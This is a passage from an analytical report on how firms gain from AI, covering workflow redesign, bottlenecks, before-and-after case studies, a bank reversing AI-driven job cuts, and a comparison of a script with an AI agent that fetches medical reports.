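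| Average minutes per job | No AI | AI at three separate steps | AI at three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done by hand | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Asking and checking | 0 | 21 | 7 |
| Redoing wrong work | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 44 | 35 |

The same tool saves 6 minutes when the steps it handles are scattered through the work and 15 minutes when they are together. To bring them together, the firm may have to redesign the work by changing its order or who does it.

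Longer chains are also riskier. All three steps are right only 73% of the time, and if AI got each step right just 60% of the time, the chain would take slightly longer than working by hand. The calculation also assumes that a final check reveals earlier mistakes, but an estimator might well approve a tidy comparison with a superseded tender.

Demirer and colleagues tested their theory on data about occupations. As they had predicted, AI did a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps that suit AI were more scattered. However, the order of the steps in each occupation came from a language model and may differ in real workplaces.

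Speeding up one step can also move the queue to the next. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that this happens in software teams, where AI produces code faster than people can verify it. If the construction firm's estimators write four tenders a week and the director has time to review five, doubling the estimators' speed raises the firm's output only from four tenders to five.

The start-up experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* provides the best evidence for redesign. Start-ups that learned how others had reorganised earned more than those that didn't. Better tools can't explain the difference, since both groups received the same access to AI models and the same technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* One field services start-up in the study rebuilt its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection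 as a sequence of AI modules. But the researchers randomised which start-ups received the information, not which ones redesigned their work.

### Cases with before-and-after figures

Established firms report large gains too. Three of the four cases below come from Pereira and colleagues. The fourth, on the American life insurer Guardian, comes from *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025).

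| Work | Before | After | What else the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing repair invoices at a logistics company | 7 staff | 2 staff | Removed redundant invoice templates |
| Recruiting at a translation company | 3 hours per role | 3 minutes per role | Mapped the hiring process and fixed it first |
| Gathering technical data at a chip maker | Over 40 hours | Under 1 hour | Tied AI adoption to company goals and bonuses |
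| Preparing insurance proposals at Guardian (a pilot) | 5 to 7 days | 24 hours | Upgraded old systems and combined scattered data |

Each of these companies got its result in one process, where it made other changes as well as adding AI. None redesigned the whole business at once. Defining a "small step" as starting with one process resolves much of the dispute, because a firm can still change that process thoroughly.

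The figures can't show how much of each gain came from AI. Removing redundant templates would presumably have saved the logistics company some work even without AI. The company also accepted an accuracy of 85%. If that is the share of invoices the system gets right, about 15,000 of its 100,000 invoices a year still need correcting, or some 60 per working day for the two remaining staff. The chip maker's figure of 40 hours is the time a service agreement allowed for gathering data, which may differ from the time it usually took. Its product testing cycle became only 20% shorter, so the huge gain in one step led to a modest gain for the whole process.

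The translation company comes closest to a fair comparison, because it had already tried AI for recruiting and failed. The first time, it did not allow for bias in its screening and expected AI to fix a broken hiring process. The second time, it fixed the process first and built the new system in about a month. This supports the critics of small steps, although the chief executive had also taken charge in the meantime, and the models had probably improved.

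Pereira and colleagues included only successful projects and relied mostly on what the companies told them. Every project whose method they could identify had proceeded by trial and revision, but failed projects may have done so just as often. Woerner and colleagues made a broader comparison and found that companies still building pilots performed below their industry's average financially, while those that had scaled AI up performed above it. This pattern roughly fits the productivity J-curve, but profitable companies can also better afford to scale up.

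The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to abandon a plan that depended on AI reducing its workload. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the union disputed this and complained to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank conceded workloads had risen and let the staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy.

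The reversal concerned the jobs rather than the bot, so it does not show that the bot was useless. A bot can reduce calls and still leave staff with more work. Suppose calls fall from 10,000 to 8,000 a week, but the average call takes seven minutes instead of five because customers first have to explain what went wrong with the bot. Total time on the phone then rises from 833 hours to 933. A firm should therefore measure the whole workload before it changes its staffing, because staffing changes are much harder to undo than a trial.

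### When conventional software does the job better

Some steps in a process do not need a language model. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional script, which follows fixed instructions, with an AI agent that chose what to click. Both fetched breast scan reports from a laboratory's website for a doctor in Brazil, and each went through the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

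| | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about what to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Documents downloaded by mistake | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The website's layout did not change during the test, so the test did not measure the agent's main advantage, which is that it may keep working after a layout change that would break a script. The agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and now old model. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but a script would probably still be faster.

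The script may not be cheaper overall, because somebody has to write it. The agent made 11 more mistakes over 142 reports. If each mistake costs $5 to correct, that adds about $0.39 per report to the $0.16 difference in running costs. If writing the script costs $2,000 more than setting up the agent, it would pay for itself after about 3,700 reports. The doctor's patients had 71 reports between them. A hospital that needs thousands of reports a month should probably pay for the script, while a single doctor might do better using the agent or doing the reports by hand.

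Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Avoid Overstretching LLMs for Every Enterprise Task*, recommend combining language models with conventional software for frequent work with clear rules. A small language model extracts the facts from an email or invoice, a database stores them, and ordinary programs apply the rules and do the calculations. They accept that large language models suit rare or open-ended tasks, such as drafting a policy. The logistics company's invoice system similarly uses a language model to match each invoice to a template and conventional software to enter the result in the accounts.

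Singh and colleagues prove that a model can't reliably answer questions that depend on records it does not consult, but this is a weak argument against assistants that can search a firm's records. Their practical argument is more convincing. A program applies a rule the same way every time, and when the result is wrong, someone can find and correct the faulty rule.
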